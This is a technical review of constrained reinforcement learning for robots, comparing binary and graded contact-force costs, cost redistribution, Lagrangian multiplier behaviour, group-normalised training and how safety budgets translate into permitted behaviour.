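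A recurrent neural network learns to predict, from each partial episode, whether the whole episode will contain a violation. The cost of a step is the change in this prediction from the step before, and a correction at the last step makes the costs add up to the true label. Suppose the predictions are 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9 as an arm moves towards a cup and hits it. The four costs are 0.1, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.4, the last being a change of 0.3 plus a correction of 0.1. If the arm swerves away in time, the prediction falls again, some of the later costs are negative and the total is 0.

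The resulting cost is graded by risk instead of force. If a label marked every force above 10 N as a violation, a 12 N strike and a 300 N strike would both have a total cost of 1, and the largest share of that cost would go to the step that did most to make the violation predictable. Gelo and colleagues caution that this step is only statistically associated with the violation and may not have caused it.

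Tests of the method used two simulated tasks, with 5,000 recorded episodes each. In one, a car drives through highway traffic and commits a violation by coming within 0.2 units of another vehicle. In the other, a robot arm reaches for a target and commits a violation by entering a spherical hazard zone. Neither task measures contact force.

With the same constrained learning algorithm, redistributed costs led to fewer violations than either the raw label or a classifier of dangerous steps. Gelo and colleagues reported a roughly fivefold reduction, with no statistically significant loss of reward. For each method they tried several budgets and evaluated the policy with the fewest violations, so the results describe each method at its best. The highway comparison of rewards gave p = 0.35, but it used only a handful of training runs and could easily have missed a moderate loss.

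Maps of the learned critics on the highway task support the account of slow spread. With the raw label, the estimated cost was close to zero everywhere except at the violation, even where the car was dangerously near other vehicles, whereas with redistributed costs it rose gradually as the car approached the violation. Redistribution also coped better with bad labels. When Gelo and colleagues moved the stopping point by up to 15 steps or flipped 20% of the labels, its violation rate changed less than those of the other methods.

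### Does redistribution leave the best policy unchanged?

Gelo and colleagues prove that redistribution preserves the optimal policy. The correction at the last step makes the redistributed costs add up to the original total in every episode, however inaccurate the prediction network is. Every policy therefore has the same expected total cost with or without redistribution, so the same policies are within budget and the Lagrangian has the same value for every policy and multiplier.

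The algebra is right for undiscounted totals, but the paper defines its constraint with a discount factor. The standard cost critic also estimates a discounted sum, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. Discounting makes the timing of a cost matter, and redistribution changes the timing. With γ = 0.99, a policy that violates the constraint in 10% of episodes, always at step 100, has an expected discounted cost of 0.1 × 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.037. If redistribution moves the whole cost 20 steps earlier, this rises to 0.045. The policy would then meet a budget of 0.04 under the original cost but exceed it under the redistributed cost.

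Safe episodes can also acquire a cost. A false alarm that adds 0.4 at step 10 and subtracts 0.4 at step 20 has a total of zero but a discounted total of 0.035. The theorem would extend to a discounted constraint only if the correction preserved the discounted total of every episode.

Gelo and colleagues set the budgets in their experiments at the 10th to 50th percentiles of the episode costs in the data. An undiscounted episode cost is either 0 or 1, so its percentiles should be 0 or 1. But different percentiles led to visibly different behaviour, which suggests that the researchers calculated these costs differently, perhaps with discounting.

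Redistributed costs also require memory, because they depend on the whole episode so far, whereas the cost in a CMDP depends on the current state and action. For example, suppose the robot can reach a state that always leads to a violation by two routes. The earlier steps on route A have already received a cost of 0.5, leaving 0.5 for later, while those on route B have received none, leaving 1. If the data contain both routes equally often, a critic that receives only the current state learns a remaining cost of 0.75. The estimated total is then 1.25 for a policy that always takes route A and 0.75 for one that always takes route B, although both policies commit a violation every time.

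The theorem also does not cover the practical benefit. Gelo and colleagues explain that real algorithms rely on learned critics rather than optimising the Lagrangian exactly, and that denser costs give those critics better targets. This is plausible, and the highway maps are consistent with it. But it means that redistribution helps by changing the policy that training finds, even in the undiscounted case, where the theoretical optimum stays the same.

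### Learning a cost from accept-or-reject labels

*TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2026) avoids the memory problem and works with even less information. Its policy trains online, but the training procedure receives neither the cost function nor the budget. A person or an automatic monitor only labels an episode, or the part of it up to a given step, as acceptable or unacceptable. The method assumes that later good behaviour cannot make an unacceptable episode acceptable again.

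A recurrent network gives each step a factor between 0 and 1. The product of the factors up to a given step is the predicted probability that no violation has occurred by then. The cost of a step is the negative logarithm of its factor, which turns the product into a sum and makes the problem an ordinary CMDP. For example, factors of 1, 0.9 and 0.5 give a probability of 0.45 and costs of 0, 0.11 and 0.69. The designer picks the share of episodes that must be acceptable, and the budget is the negative logarithm of that share, or 0.105 for 90%. Because these costs depend on the past, Low and colleagues give the policy and the cost critic the network's running summary of the episode as well as the current state.

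This procedure changes which policies are allowed, and Low and colleagues do not claim otherwise. Limiting the average negative logarithm to 0.105 is stricter than requiring an average probability of 90%. Suppose the network assigns a probability of 1 to acceptable episodes and 0.01 to unacceptable ones. Requiring an average of 90% would allow about 10% of episodes to be unacceptable. But each unacceptable episode has a cost of 4.6, so a budget of 0.105 allows only 2.3%.

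Low and colleagues tested TraCeS on 12 simulated movement tasks with hidden binary costs, such as exceeding a speed limit or leaving a permitted area. An episode became unacceptable once its total cost passed 25. The trained policies' average costs stayed under 25 on all 12 tasks, ranging from 11.3 to 24.7. A simpler network that learned a cost and a threshold from binary labels went over 25 on seven tasks. The Lagrangian version of PPO, which had the true cost, went over on five but earned more reward than TraCeS on 11. On HalfCheetah, TraCeS stayed under the limit but had a lower reward than Lagrangian PPO and a higher cost, 22.4 against 2.1.

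The learned cost tends to peak near the step at which the hidden total passes 25. The earlier unsafe steps contributed just as much to that total, so the peak mostly marks when the label changed. Low and colleagues therefore describe the learned costs as useful for control, not as a recovery of the true costs.

The labels also came more often than once per episode. In the speed-limit tasks, each labelled episode of 1,000 steps had 50 labels, one every 20 steps, and training used about 2,600 to 8,800 labelled episodes for each of the 12 tasks. With 1,000 labelled episodes, widening the interval from 20 to 100 steps reduced Walker2d's reward from 1,657 to 1,380 and raised its average cost from 22.6 to 28.0, but slightly improved both reward and cost for Ant, a four-legged robot. With 5,000 labelled episodes and only one label at the end of each, Ant's average cost was 16.6, within the limit,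 while HalfCheetah's was 50.8, twice the limit, and varied widely between training runs.

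## Which cost gives Lagrangian training a better gradient?

A binary cost has zero slope with respect to force on both sides of its threshold. Lagrangian training can still use it because a policy gradient differentiates the probability of the robot's actions, not the cost. That probability changes smoothly with the policy's parameters even where the cost jumps.

### How a 0/1 cost produces a gradient

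Let θ stand for the policy's parameters, τ for an episode, p(τ) for the probability of that episode under the policy, and C(τ) for its total cost. The expected cost is J = ∫ p(τ) C(τ) dτ. Only p(τ) depends on θ, because the cost of a given episode is the same whichever policy produced it. Since ∇p = p ∇log p, the gradient is:

∇J = E[C(τ) ∇log p(τ)]

The probability of an episode is the product of the probabilities of its starting state, transitions and actions. Only the action probabilities depend on θ, so ∇log p(τ) is the sum of ∇log π(a|s) over the steps. The formula uses the cost's value but not its derivative.

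Suppose a robot's peak force F in each episode follows a normal distribution with mean μ and a standard deviation of 5 N, and training can adjust only μ. The derivative of log p with respect to μ is (F − μ)/25. With μ = 20 N, this derivative is −0.24 for an episode that peaks at 14 N and 0.24 for one that peaks at 26 N. If the threshold f is 20 N, the binary costs of these episodes are 0 and 1, and the estimated slope is (0 × −0.24 + 1 × 0.24)/2 = 0.12. The hinge costs are 0 and 6, which give a slope of 0.72. Both slopes are positive, so training lowers μ with either cost.

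As the number of episodes grows, the estimates converge to the slope of the expected cost. For the binary cost, this slope is the probability density of the force at the threshold. For the hinge cost, it is the probability that the force exceeds the threshold, and for the squared hinge cost, it is twice the expected excess.

| Mean peak force μ | Binary (per N) | Hinge | Squared hinge (N) |
|---|---|---|---|
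| 10 N | 0.011 | 0.023 | 0.085 |
| 20 N | 0.080 | 0.50 | 4.0 |
| 30 N | 0.011 | 0.98 | 20 |
| 40 N | 0.00003 | about 1 | 40 |

The columns have different units, so a larger number in one column does not mean a better gradient. The useful comparison is how each column changes with μ. The binary slope peaks at the threshold and falls symmetrically on either side. From 20 N to 40 N, it shrinks by a factor of about 3,000, while the hinge slope doubles and the squared hinge slope grows tenfold.

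The binary gradient vanishes at 40 N because almost every episode has the same cost. An episode at 30 N is an improvement on one at 40 N, but both cost 1. Only about one episode in 32,000 stays below 20 N, and until training samples one, the costs provide no evidence that less force would help. This is a serious weakness if training starts from a policy that hits things hard.

Below the threshold, the comparison favours the binary cost. At 10 N its slope is still 14% of its value at the threshold, compared with 5% for the hinge and 2% for the squared hinge. Once violations are rare, a graded cost therefore loses more of its push than a binary one does. (The variance caused by rare violations affects both.)

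More varied behaviour also gives the binary cost a larger gradient. Raising the standard deviation from 5 N to 10 N increases the binary slope at 40 N about 200 times, to 0.0054, because some episodes now fall below the threshold by chance. But the added variation also produces some harder impacts, which may be unacceptable on a physical robot.

### Gradients through a simulator or a critic

Another way to calculate the slope is to use a differentiable simulator, which computes how much each force would change if the policy changed slightly. By the chain rule, this is then multiplied by the derivative of the cost. In the normal example, F = μ + 5ε, where ε is random noise held fixed as μ changes. Raising μ by 1 N raises every force by 1 N, so the estimate is the average derivative of the cost with respect to F.

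For the binary cost, this derivative is zero everywhere except at the threshold, where it does not exist. The estimated slope is therefore zero however many episodes are collected, even at μ = 20 N, where the true slope is 0.080. For the hinge cost, the derivative is 1 above the threshold and 0 below it, so its average is the probability of a violation, which is the correct slope.

*Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?* (2022) shows that discontinuities bias gradients taken through a simulator, while gradients from sampled costs stay unbiased. Smoothing the step only partly fixes this. If the cost rises from 0 to 1 along a straight ramp 0.1 N wide, centred on the threshold, the ramp has a slope of 10, but only 0.8% of forces land on it when μ = 20 N. About 45% of batches of 100 episodes therefore have no forces on the ramp and give a gradient estimate of zero. The paper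 calls this problem empirical bias and proposes a weighted mix of the two kinds of gradient that relies on sampled costs near discontinuities.

With a graded cost, the motion itself can still be discontinuous. If a tiny change in an arm's path turns a near miss into a 30 N strike, a hinge cost with a 10 N threshold jumps from 0 to 20. A follow-up, *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?* (2026), still describes contact-rich dynamics as a source of bias or instability in simulator gradients. Later methods give these gradients less weight when they look unreliable.

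Some algorithms cannot train on a binary cost. *Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Gorbov, Latyshev and Panov, 2026) compares its method with SafeHIRO, whose safety layer needs a differentiable cost. SafeHIRO could not run on the binary version of a driving task, so the paper reports SafeHIRO results only with a cost based on distance to the walls.

A third method, which many robot-learning algorithms use, is to differentiate a learned critic with respect to the action. This works with a binary cost because the critic estimates an expectation, which can vary smoothly with the action. In *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, the cost is 1 when two agents come within 0.2 units of each other, and the critic learns the expected discounted frequency of such collisions. However, a critic for a binary cost should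 flatten out where a violation is almost certain, so it would still give little gradient far above the threshold.

The Lagrangian can compensate for this to some extent. *Constrained Flow Policy Updates* (2026) compares three ways of weighting the slope of the cost critic Q_c in the policy update. Let h be the limit on the critic's prediction and ρ a chosen constant, with a cutoff at h − λ/ρ:

- Standard: the weight is always λ.
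- Hinge: the weight is λ above the cutoff and 0 below it.
- Augmented: the weight is ρ times the amount by which Q_c exceeds the cutoff, and 0 below it.

The hinge applies to the critic's prediction, so it can be used with a binary cost. With λ = 0.4, ρ = 4 and h = 0.2, the cutoff is 0.1. All three weights are 0.4 at Q_c = 0.2. At Q_c = 1, the highest possible prediction if a binary violation ends the episode, the augmented weight is 3.6. The larger weight strengthens a weak slope but cannot create one where the critic is flat. A critic trained on forces could predict an excess of 20 N, which would give a weight of 79.6 with the same settings. An augmented term tuned for one kind of cost can therefore be far too strong for the other.

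### Units and the size of the multiplier's step

In principle, the choice of units should not matter. Multiplying every cost and the budget by the same number k leaves the same policies within budget. The ideal multiplier becomes k times smaller, and its product with the cost stays the same.

The usual multiplier update does depend on k. With scaled costs it becomes λ ← λ + ηk(J − d), where J and d are in the original units. The penalty on one original unit of cost is w = kλ, so each update changes w by ηk²(J − d), which in effect multiplies the step size by k². Switching from newtons to kilonewtons (k = 0.001) makes the penalty adapt a million times more slowly unless the designer multiplies η by a million. For the same initial λ, the starting penalty is also multiplied by k.

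A 0/1 cost has no physical unit, which partly explains why the same multiplier settings can work across tasks. Its scale still depends on whether the designer averages violations per step or sums them over an episode. In a 1,000-step episode, that choice changes k by a factor of 1,000 and the effective step size by a factor of a million.

Experiments confirm the sensitivity to scale. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) reports that two Lagrangian methods often trained unstably or reached poor trade-offs, depending on the multiplier's step size. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (2020) rescaled the reward instead of the cost and found that learning stayed the same when the multiplier's settings scaled with the reward. Balancing reward and cost by the size of their gradients kept learning roughly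 the same at every reward scale without changing those settings. This balancing should suit a force cost with arbitrary units, but with a binary cost it would mostly enlarge noise when the force is far over the threshold.

In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Jain, Kolb and Ravichandar (2023) tested the effect of scaling the cost and budget together. They trained a simulated robot hand with 24 joints to pick up a ball and carry it to a target, while keeping the hand inside a cylinder on its way to the ball. Leaving the cylinder incurred a fixed penalty. They compared three scales, including a penalty of 0.1 with a budget of 2.5 and a penalty of 10 with a budget of 250, so the permitted number of violations stayed the same. Violations fell at about the same rate at all three scales, but the task took longer to learn with higher penalties.

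Jain and colleagues used Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which calculates a new multiplier at every update. Scaling the cost and the budget together cancels out of that calculation, so the k² effect does not explain this slowdown. A plausible cause is the cost critic, whose training targets grew with the penalty. If so, even an algorithm that calculates its multiplier exactly can be sensitive to units through its neural networks. The constraint concerned position and the penalty was fixed, so the experiment shows the effect of scaling but does not compare binary with graded costs.

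### When one large force moves the multiplier

With a graded cost, a single impact can dominate the multiplier update. Suppose each update uses 100 episodes, and the hinge budget is 0.1 N per episode. A batch with one violation, 10 N above the threshold, is exactly on budget, so the multiplier does not change. If the excess is 1,000 N instead, the average cost is 10 N and the multiplier rises by 9.9η. A batch with no violations lowers it by 0.1η, so it takes 99 such batches to reverse the increase. In the meantime, the robot may learn to avoid contact that the task requires.

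A binary cost with a budget of 1% would leave the multiplier unchanged in both cases. The multiplier can rise by 99 times as much as it falls after a clean batch, but only if all 100 episodes contain a violation. This stability is an advantage if the 1,000 N reading came from a simulator error, but if the force was real, the multiplier has not responded to the most important event in the batch.

Clipping the excess at 50 N reduces the average cost in the example to 0.5 N, and four clean batches then undo the rise. But with a threshold of 20 N, the clipped cost is flat above 70 N, so a policy whose forces centre on 100 N with a standard deviation of 5 N gets almost no gradient from it. The cap should therefore be well above any force the policy is likely to produce early in training. Because clipping changes the average, the designer also has to set the budget for the clipped cost.

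Capping the multiplier can in effect turn it into a fixed penalty. *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* uses a collision budget of zero and keeps the multiplier between zero and a maximum. The multiplier can never fall under this budget, because a measured cost cannot be negative. If collisions keep happening, it reaches the maximum and stays there for the rest of training.

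*Value constrained model-free continuous control* (Bohez, Abdolmaleki and colleagues, 2019) handles large multipliers by normalising the whole objective. It minimises a cost subject to a minimum reward, so its multiplier acts on the reward, but the same idea applies to a cost constraint. Training then uses (r − λc)/(1 + λ) instead of r − λc. With λ = 99, the reward has a weight of 1% and the cost 99%, and the weights stay bounded however large λ becomes. The objective itself is bounded only if the reward and cost are. A binary cost is always bounded at each step, but a force need not be.

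### Why the multiplier switches on and off

For a fixed policy with expected cost J and budget d, the part of the Lagrangian that depends on the multiplier λ is λ(d − J). This is linear in λ, so its minimum is at one end of the permitted range. Yu, Song and colleagues (2026) point out in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that the minimizing multiplier is therefore zero when the policy is under budget and the maximum when it is over, even if the cost estimate is perfect.

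With a budget of 25 and a maximum multiplier of 10, a policy with a cost of 24.9 would get a multiplier of 0, and one with a cost of 25.1 would get 10. Grading the cost does not remove this jump, because the exact response depends only on whether the cost is above or below the budget. Ordinary training takes small steps instead, so the size of the violation affects how fast the multiplier changes. These steps also introduce a delay, so the multiplier can keep rising while the policy is already improving and stay too high after the policy is safe. As a result, the multiplier and the policy can oscillate.

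The binary cost can make this delay worse. In the normal example, a policy at 40 N violates the constraint in nearly every episode, so the multiplier rises at every update while the gradient stays close to zero. If exploration or the reward eventually moves the policy towards 20 N, the accumulated multiplier is applied to a gradient 3,000 times larger, and the correction can be much stronger than the robot needs. With a hinge cost, the gradient acts from the start, though the larger average cost also makes the multiplier rise faster.

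*Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017), which introduced CPO, gives an example of the delay in the other direction. A simulated four-legged robot trained with ordinary multiplier updates stayed roughly within its limit until it learned to run, at around iteration 350. Its cost then spiked because the multiplier could not rise quickly enough. Starting the multiplier at 1,000 kept a simpler simulated robot within its limit but could substantially reduce its reward.

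One remedy is PID control, which sets the multiplier from the current violation (the proportional term), the accumulated violation (the integral term) and the trend in violations (the derivative term). After a single large impact, the proportional term drops back at the next batch without a violation, while the integral term still decays slowly. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) replaces the controller's fixed budget with a target that changes during training, and adapts one of its gains. Versions with either feature removed still performed better than PID on the two navigation tasks tested.

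Yu and colleagues change the function that the multiplier minimises. Adding λ²/(2β), where β is a chosen constant, gives λ = β(J − d) above the budget and zero below it, up to the maximum. The jump becomes a slope, but the penalty still starts only after the policy has gone over budget. They therefore add a further term:

T log E[exp((R − λC)/T)]

Here R and C are an episode's total reward and cost, and T controls how much extra weight the average gives to episodes with a high penalised reward, R − λC. If every episode has the same cost, this term makes the multiplier equal to β(2J − d), so it becomes positive once J exceeds half the budget, d/2. With d = 25, J = 15 and β = 0.1, the multiplier is 0.5 even though the policy is within budget.

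The procedure computes a new multiplier from recent episodes, so the effect of one severe impact does not accumulate over many updates. It also has no multiplier step size to tune. The units still matter, because β must be divided by k² when the costs are multiplied by k. On HASARD, a set of tasks based on first-person images, the method had a higher average reward than a human baseline in six of 18 settings while staying within the average cost budget. These results are for policies in general and do not test contact force.

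### Scoring rollouts against their group

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) trains a policy without a critic. It samples several rollouts, or trial episodes, from the same starting situation and scores each against the others. For costs, the score is:

A = (rollout's cost − group's mean cost) / group's standard deviation

If every rollout in a group has the same cost, every score is zero and the group provides no safety signal. With a binary cost for the whole rollout, a group provides a signal only if some rollouts violate the constraint and others don't. For eight rollouts and a 1% violation rate, the probability of such a mix is 1 − 0.99⁸ − 0.01⁸, or about 7.7%. Almost all of the other 92.3% of groups contain no violations.

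A hinge cost with the same threshold does not make more of these groups useful, since eight safe rollouts all have a cost of zero. It also adds almost no information to the useful groups. Suppose one rollout exceeds the threshold by x newtons and the other seven don't exceed it. The mean cost is x/8 and the standard deviation is 0.33x. The violating rollout scores 2.65 and each of the others scores −0.38, whether x is 1 or 300, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the severity. At a 1% violation rate, about 97% of useful groups contain exactly one violation, so binary and hinge costs lead to nearly the same policy updates.

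Severity does matter when a group contains several violations. If two rollouts have excesses of 5 N and 100 N and the other six have none, the mean is 13.1 N. The 100 N rollout scores 2.64, and the 5 N rollout scores −0.25, which is better than average. The cost term therefore makes the mild violation more likely, though less so than the safe rollouts, which score −0.40. With a binary cost, both violations score 1.73. Early in training, when 99% of rollouts may violate the constraint, the binary cost is again informative in only 7.7% of groups, while a hinge cost can still separate hard impacts from milder ones in nearly all of them.

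A linear cost usually differs between rollouts even when none is dangerous. But dividing by the standard deviation gives every group the same spread of scores, so a group whose forces range from 1.0 to 1.2 N can influence the policy as much as one whose forces range from 0 to 300 N. Setting a small minimum for the standard deviation would limit this effect.

The gradient also depends on whether training combines reward and cost before or after normalising them. Suppose four of eight rollouts succeed, with a reward of 1, and four fail, with a reward of 0. If the reward is normalised alone, success and failure differ by 2. Now let one successful rollout have an excess of 300 N, with a multiplier of λ = 0.1. If training computes r − λc before normalising, that one penalty of 30 raises the standard deviation to 9.7. The difference between success and failure among the other rollouts then shrinks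 to 0.1, which almost erases the task signal for the group.

Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026) analyse this effect in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*. When training combines the reward and costs before normalising them, the effective weight of each cost is its multiplier λ times its standard deviation, divided by the standard deviation of the combined signal. Changing one multiplier therefore also changes the influence of the reward and of every other constraint. They recommend normalising the reward and each cost separately before combining them with the multipliers.

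They tested both orders with indicator costs in a 10 × 10 grid world with lava and a limited battery. The budget allowed violations of each constraint in 1% of cases. Combining first drove both violation rates close to zero early in training, even though the multipliers were small, because the effective weights were larger and much noisier. Normalising first let the violation rates rise towards the permitted 1%, and training varied less between runs.

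On NAVSIM-v2, a driving benchmark, the target was to satisfy each of three constraints in 99% of cases. Separate normalisation raised the share of ordinary scenes in which a vehicle trained with GRPO stayed on the drivable area from 88.7% to 92.8%, and the overall driving score from 0.743 to 0.774. It still missed the target for all three constraints, though driving direction was close at 98.9%. Lagrangian PPO, which uses a critic, avoided at-fault collisions in 98.6% of these scenes, compared with 95.7% for GRPO with separate normalisation. It also had a higher overall score on a harder set of synthetic scenes, 0.536 against 0.516. Separate normalisation therefore clearly improves GRPO, but these results give no reason to prefer GRPO to a critic-based method for safety.

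Normalising the costs affects only the policy update, because the multiplier update compares the average unnormalised cost with the budget. With a hinge cost, a 300 N impact would therefore raise the multiplier far more than a 1 N violation, even if both had the same normalised score within their groups. The higher multiplier would make training more cautious about all violations, without focusing it on the hard impacts.

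### SafeDojo

*SafeDojo* (2026) applies separate normalisation to a VLA model that moves objects around obstacles. The policy trains inside a world model, which predicts future video frames from the robot's proposed actions, so the robot can learn without colliding with anything. The cost comes from a network that predicts the probability of touching an obstacle at each step. For each set of four tasks, this network was trained on 1,500 simulated episodes with binary contact labels, and half of the episodes included collisions.

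The cost of a rollout is the average of its 16 highest contact probabilities, and the budget is 0.2. A rollout with three certain contact steps and no other risk has a cost of 3/16, or 0.19, which is within budget. With four such steps, the cost is 0.25, which is over budget. Like Gelo and colleagues' redistributed costs, this cost is graded by risk rather than force. It can differ between rollouts even when none of them makes contact, which avoids the groups of identical zeros that a 0/1 cost produces. However, in a group of very safe rollouts, normalisation also enlarges small errors in the predicted probabilities.

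On the simulated tasks with obstacles close to the target object, SafeDojo completed 53.25% of episodes without touching an obstacle. The best competing method, SafeVLA, which also trains under a cost constraint, completed 45.00%. When the obstacles were further away but in the robot's path, an arrangement absent from training, the two methods were nearly equal, at 49.62% and 49.50%. On physical robots, SafeDojo completed 35 of 50 trials safely (70%), compared with 18 (36%) for SafeVLA. Each of the five physical tasks had only ten trials, but the overall difference is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

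These comparisons change the whole training method, so they do not isolate the effect of the cost. An ablation on one simulated task comes closer to doing so. Removing the safety network reduced safe success from 48% to 38%. Replacing the adaptive multiplier with a fixed one reduced it only to 46%, while overall task success rose from 60% to 68%. The percentages are multiples of 2, which suggests 50 episodes per setting. If so, the drop from 48% to 46% is a difference of one episode.

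The initial multiplier mattered much more. Safe success was 38% with an initial value of 0.1, 58% with 0.2 and 26% with 0.6. SafeDojo makes only 20 to 100 policy updates, and its multiplier has a step size of 0.05. Because the cost lies between 0 and 1, the multiplier can rise by at most 0.04 per update and fall by at most 0.01. At the selected checkpoint's average cost of 0.101, it would need about 40 updates to fall from 0.2 to zero. Such a short training run therefore depends heavily on a hand-picked starting weight, a dependence the Lagrangian method is supposed to remove.

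The binary labels also limit what the results can show about harm. *SafeDojo* acknowledges that the labels do not capture contact force or distance to an obstacle. The robot touched obstacles less often, but its remaining contacts could have become softer or harder, or stayed the same.

### Has anyone compared the two costs directly?

No published experiment seems to have changed only the contact-force cost, from binary to graded, while keeping the robot and the Lagrangian algorithm the same. Such a test would need budgets that allow comparable behaviour. For example, the hinge budget could be set to the average excess of a policy that meets the binary budget. The multiplier step size would also need to be tuned separately for each cost, because the k² effect could otherwise determine the result. The test would have to measure both the violation rate and the distribution of forces, since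 each cost directly affects only one of them.

Gelo and colleagues' test of redistributed costs comes close, because it kept the learning algorithm the same, but it did not involve force.

An older test in *Constrained Policy Optimization* compares a 0/1 cost for unsafe states with the same cost plus the predicted probability of entering an unsafe state soon. The added term generally improved compliance with the original constraint and almost fully offset the algorithm's approximation errors. However, the paper's algorithm, CPO, nearly met the constraint without the term, and the paper reports the results only as learning curves. The term is never negative, so adding it under the same budget also makes the constraint stricter. Part of the improvement may come from this safety margin instead of a better gradient.

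Gorbov and colleagues trained their own method on both versions of the driving task and report the same reward (750.1) and the same value on the benchmark's safety metric (−228.7) for each. These results are weak evidence that the costs are interchangeable, because two separately trained neural policies would rarely match to the last reported digit on both measures. The figures may come from one run, or from training that reduced both costs to the same safe-or-unsafe label.

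*COP-Q* (2026) shows that an algorithm designed around graded signals can have trouble with binary ones. Its method combines several critics using a calculation based on how their estimates vary together. When the signal was only whether a simulated robot was still upright, the critics' safety estimates became so similar that this calculation could break down numerically. The method then had no safety advantage over a simpler pair of independent critics, and its training was particularly unstable for a one-legged hopper and a humanoid. Falling differs from hitting something too hard, but a binary force cost that is zero on nearly every step could cause the same difficulty.

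## What does a safety budget mean under each cost?

The unit of a safety budget depends on the cost. A budget of 25 can mean 25 violating steps, 25 newton-steps or 25 newton-seconds, and these allow very different behaviour. Comparing a binary cost with a graded one therefore requires stating what each budget allows the robot to do.

### Budgets in plain terms

Suppose an episode lasts 20 seconds and the robot acts 50 times per second, or 1,000 steps in all. The table shows what one example budget means under each common way of totalling a cost.

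| Cost | Budget | What it allows on average |
|---|---|---|
| Binary, summed over steps | 25 | 25 violating steps per episode (2.5% of steps, or half a second) |
| Binary, one flag per episode | 0.025 | A violation in one episode out of 40 |
| Force, summed over steps | 250 newton-steps | 5 N for one second, or 0.25 N throughout |
| Impulse, summed over steps | 5 N·s | 5 N for one second, or 0.25 N throughout |
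| Largest excess in the episode | 0.5 N | A peak 0.5 N above the threshold |

The first budget, from Safety Gym, is also expressed by Ray and colleagues as a cost rate of 0.025. It limits the time a robot spends in violation, not the number of unsafe events. One robot could meet it exactly by violating the constraint for 25 steps in every episode. Another could do so with 39 episodes free of violations and a fortieth that is unsafe at every step. If each episode were instead flagged once for containing any violation, the violation rate would be 100% for the first robot and 2.5% for the second.

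A budget on the step count can still guarantee a limit on violating episodes, because the probability of at least one violation is never higher than the expected number of violating steps. To guarantee violations in at most 2.5% of episodes, the designer has to set the step budget at 0.025, a thousandth of Safety Gym's budget. This is stricter than a flag budget of 0.025. If each violating episode has five violating steps, the step budget allows only one violating episode in 200. The two budgets are equivalent if the episode ends at the first violation.

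The meaning of a budget on a sum also depends on the control rate. If the rate doubles from 50 to 100 steps per second, 25 violating steps last a quarter of a second instead of half a second. A one-second push of 5 N adds up to 500 newton-steps instead of 250, so the budget of 250 allows the push for only half a second. Impulse avoids this problem because it multiplies each force by the length of the step. An average per step avoids it too, since 2.5% of steps is the same share of the time at either rate.

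A robot can lower either its total or its average cost without touching anything more gently. It can reduce the total by ending the episode early, and the average by making the episode longer. For example, a robot that finishes its task in 20 seconds and then stands still for another 20 halves its violation rate.

The budget for the squared hinge is the least intuitive because its unit is newtons squared. Dividing the total cost by the number of steps and taking the square root gives the root-mean-square excess, which is never smaller than the average excess. A budget of 1,000 N² over 1,000 steps allows an excess of 1 N at every step, but a single step with an excess of about 32 N would use all of it.

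### Kim and colleagues' two kinds of constraint

Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023), in *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints*, trained walking robots with some budgets that limit a probability and others that limit an average. In their formulas, s is the current state, a the action and s′ the next state:

- Probabilistic constraint: C = 0 if (s, a, s′) is in an allowed set, and 1 otherwise. The budget is E[C] ≤ D, where D is between 0 and 1.
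- Average constraint: C = f(s, a, s′), where f is a physical quantity. The budget is E[f] ≤ D, where D has the same unit as f.

The expected value of a 0/1 cost is the probability that it equals 1, so a budget on this cost limits how often a violation occurs. Kim and colleagues use it for conditions that should hold at every step, such as keeping the joints within their range, keeping the body off the ground and touching the terrain only with the feet. In principle the budget D should then be zero, but they set it to 0.025 for most of these constraints because a policy whose actions vary randomly can hardly avoid every violation.

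The average constraint is for quantities that the robot should keep low but cannot keep at zero. The main example is the speed of a foot while it touches the ground. Some sliding is unavoidable on a slippery surface, so forbidding it would make little sense, but a designer can easily require the average speed to stay below 0.2 m/s. The height of the feet is constrained in the same way.

The framework had six probabilistic and five average constraints. In simulation, all seven robots tested (six four-legged and one two-legged) met every limit. The table shows four of the constraints.

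| Constraint | Type | Limit | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact other than the feet | Probabilistic | 0.025 | 0.002 to 0.008 |
| Joints out of range | Probabilistic | 0.025 | 0.011 to 0.019 |
| Feet out of step with the gait | Probabilistic | 0.25 | 0.12 to 0.17 |
| Sliding speed, four-legged robots | Average | 0.2 m/s | 0.10 to 0.15 m/s |

Some of the probabilistic limits apply to the average share of joints or feet in violation rather than to the probability of any violation. The joint cost is the share of joints out of range, so on a robot with 12 joints, a limit of 0.025 would let one joint be out of range 30% of the time. Similarly, a gait limit of 0.25 on a four-legged robot would let one foot be out of step all the time. The average cost equals the probability that something is wrong only if the cost is 1 for any violation, as in the contact constraint.

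Kim and colleagues also checked three constraints on about 25 minutes of outdoor data from a physical robot. The costs were 0.007 for joint position, 0.001 for joint velocity and 0.002 for joint torque, all well below 0.025. They checked only what the sensors measured directly, which excluded the body contact constraint. That constraint is the closest to a collision cost, although it does not measure force.

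Kim and colleagues give a worked example of why a budget can be easier to set than a penalty weight. Their starting policy made unwanted contact at a rate of 0.32. When they added a contact penalty to the reward, a weight of 1 reduced the rate to 0.21, a weight of 100 to 0.02 and a weight of 10,000 to almost zero. A budget of 0.025 reduced it to almost zero on the first attempt. Fixing contact, sliding and gait took nine rounds of training with weights and three with budgets, though the exact count depends on how well the engineer guesses the weights.

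### How the algorithm changes the budget

The low costs in the table come partly from the training method. Kim and colleagues added a logarithmic barrier to the objective instead of using the Lagrangian method. This term falls steeply as a cost approaches its limit, and still pushes the cost down slightly when it is well below the limit. They compared it with P3O, which stops penalising a cost once it is within its limit. Sliding speed ended at its limit of 0.2 m/s with P3O and at 0.15 m/s with the barrier, while the joint-position cost ended at 0.025 with P3O and 0.015 with the barrier.

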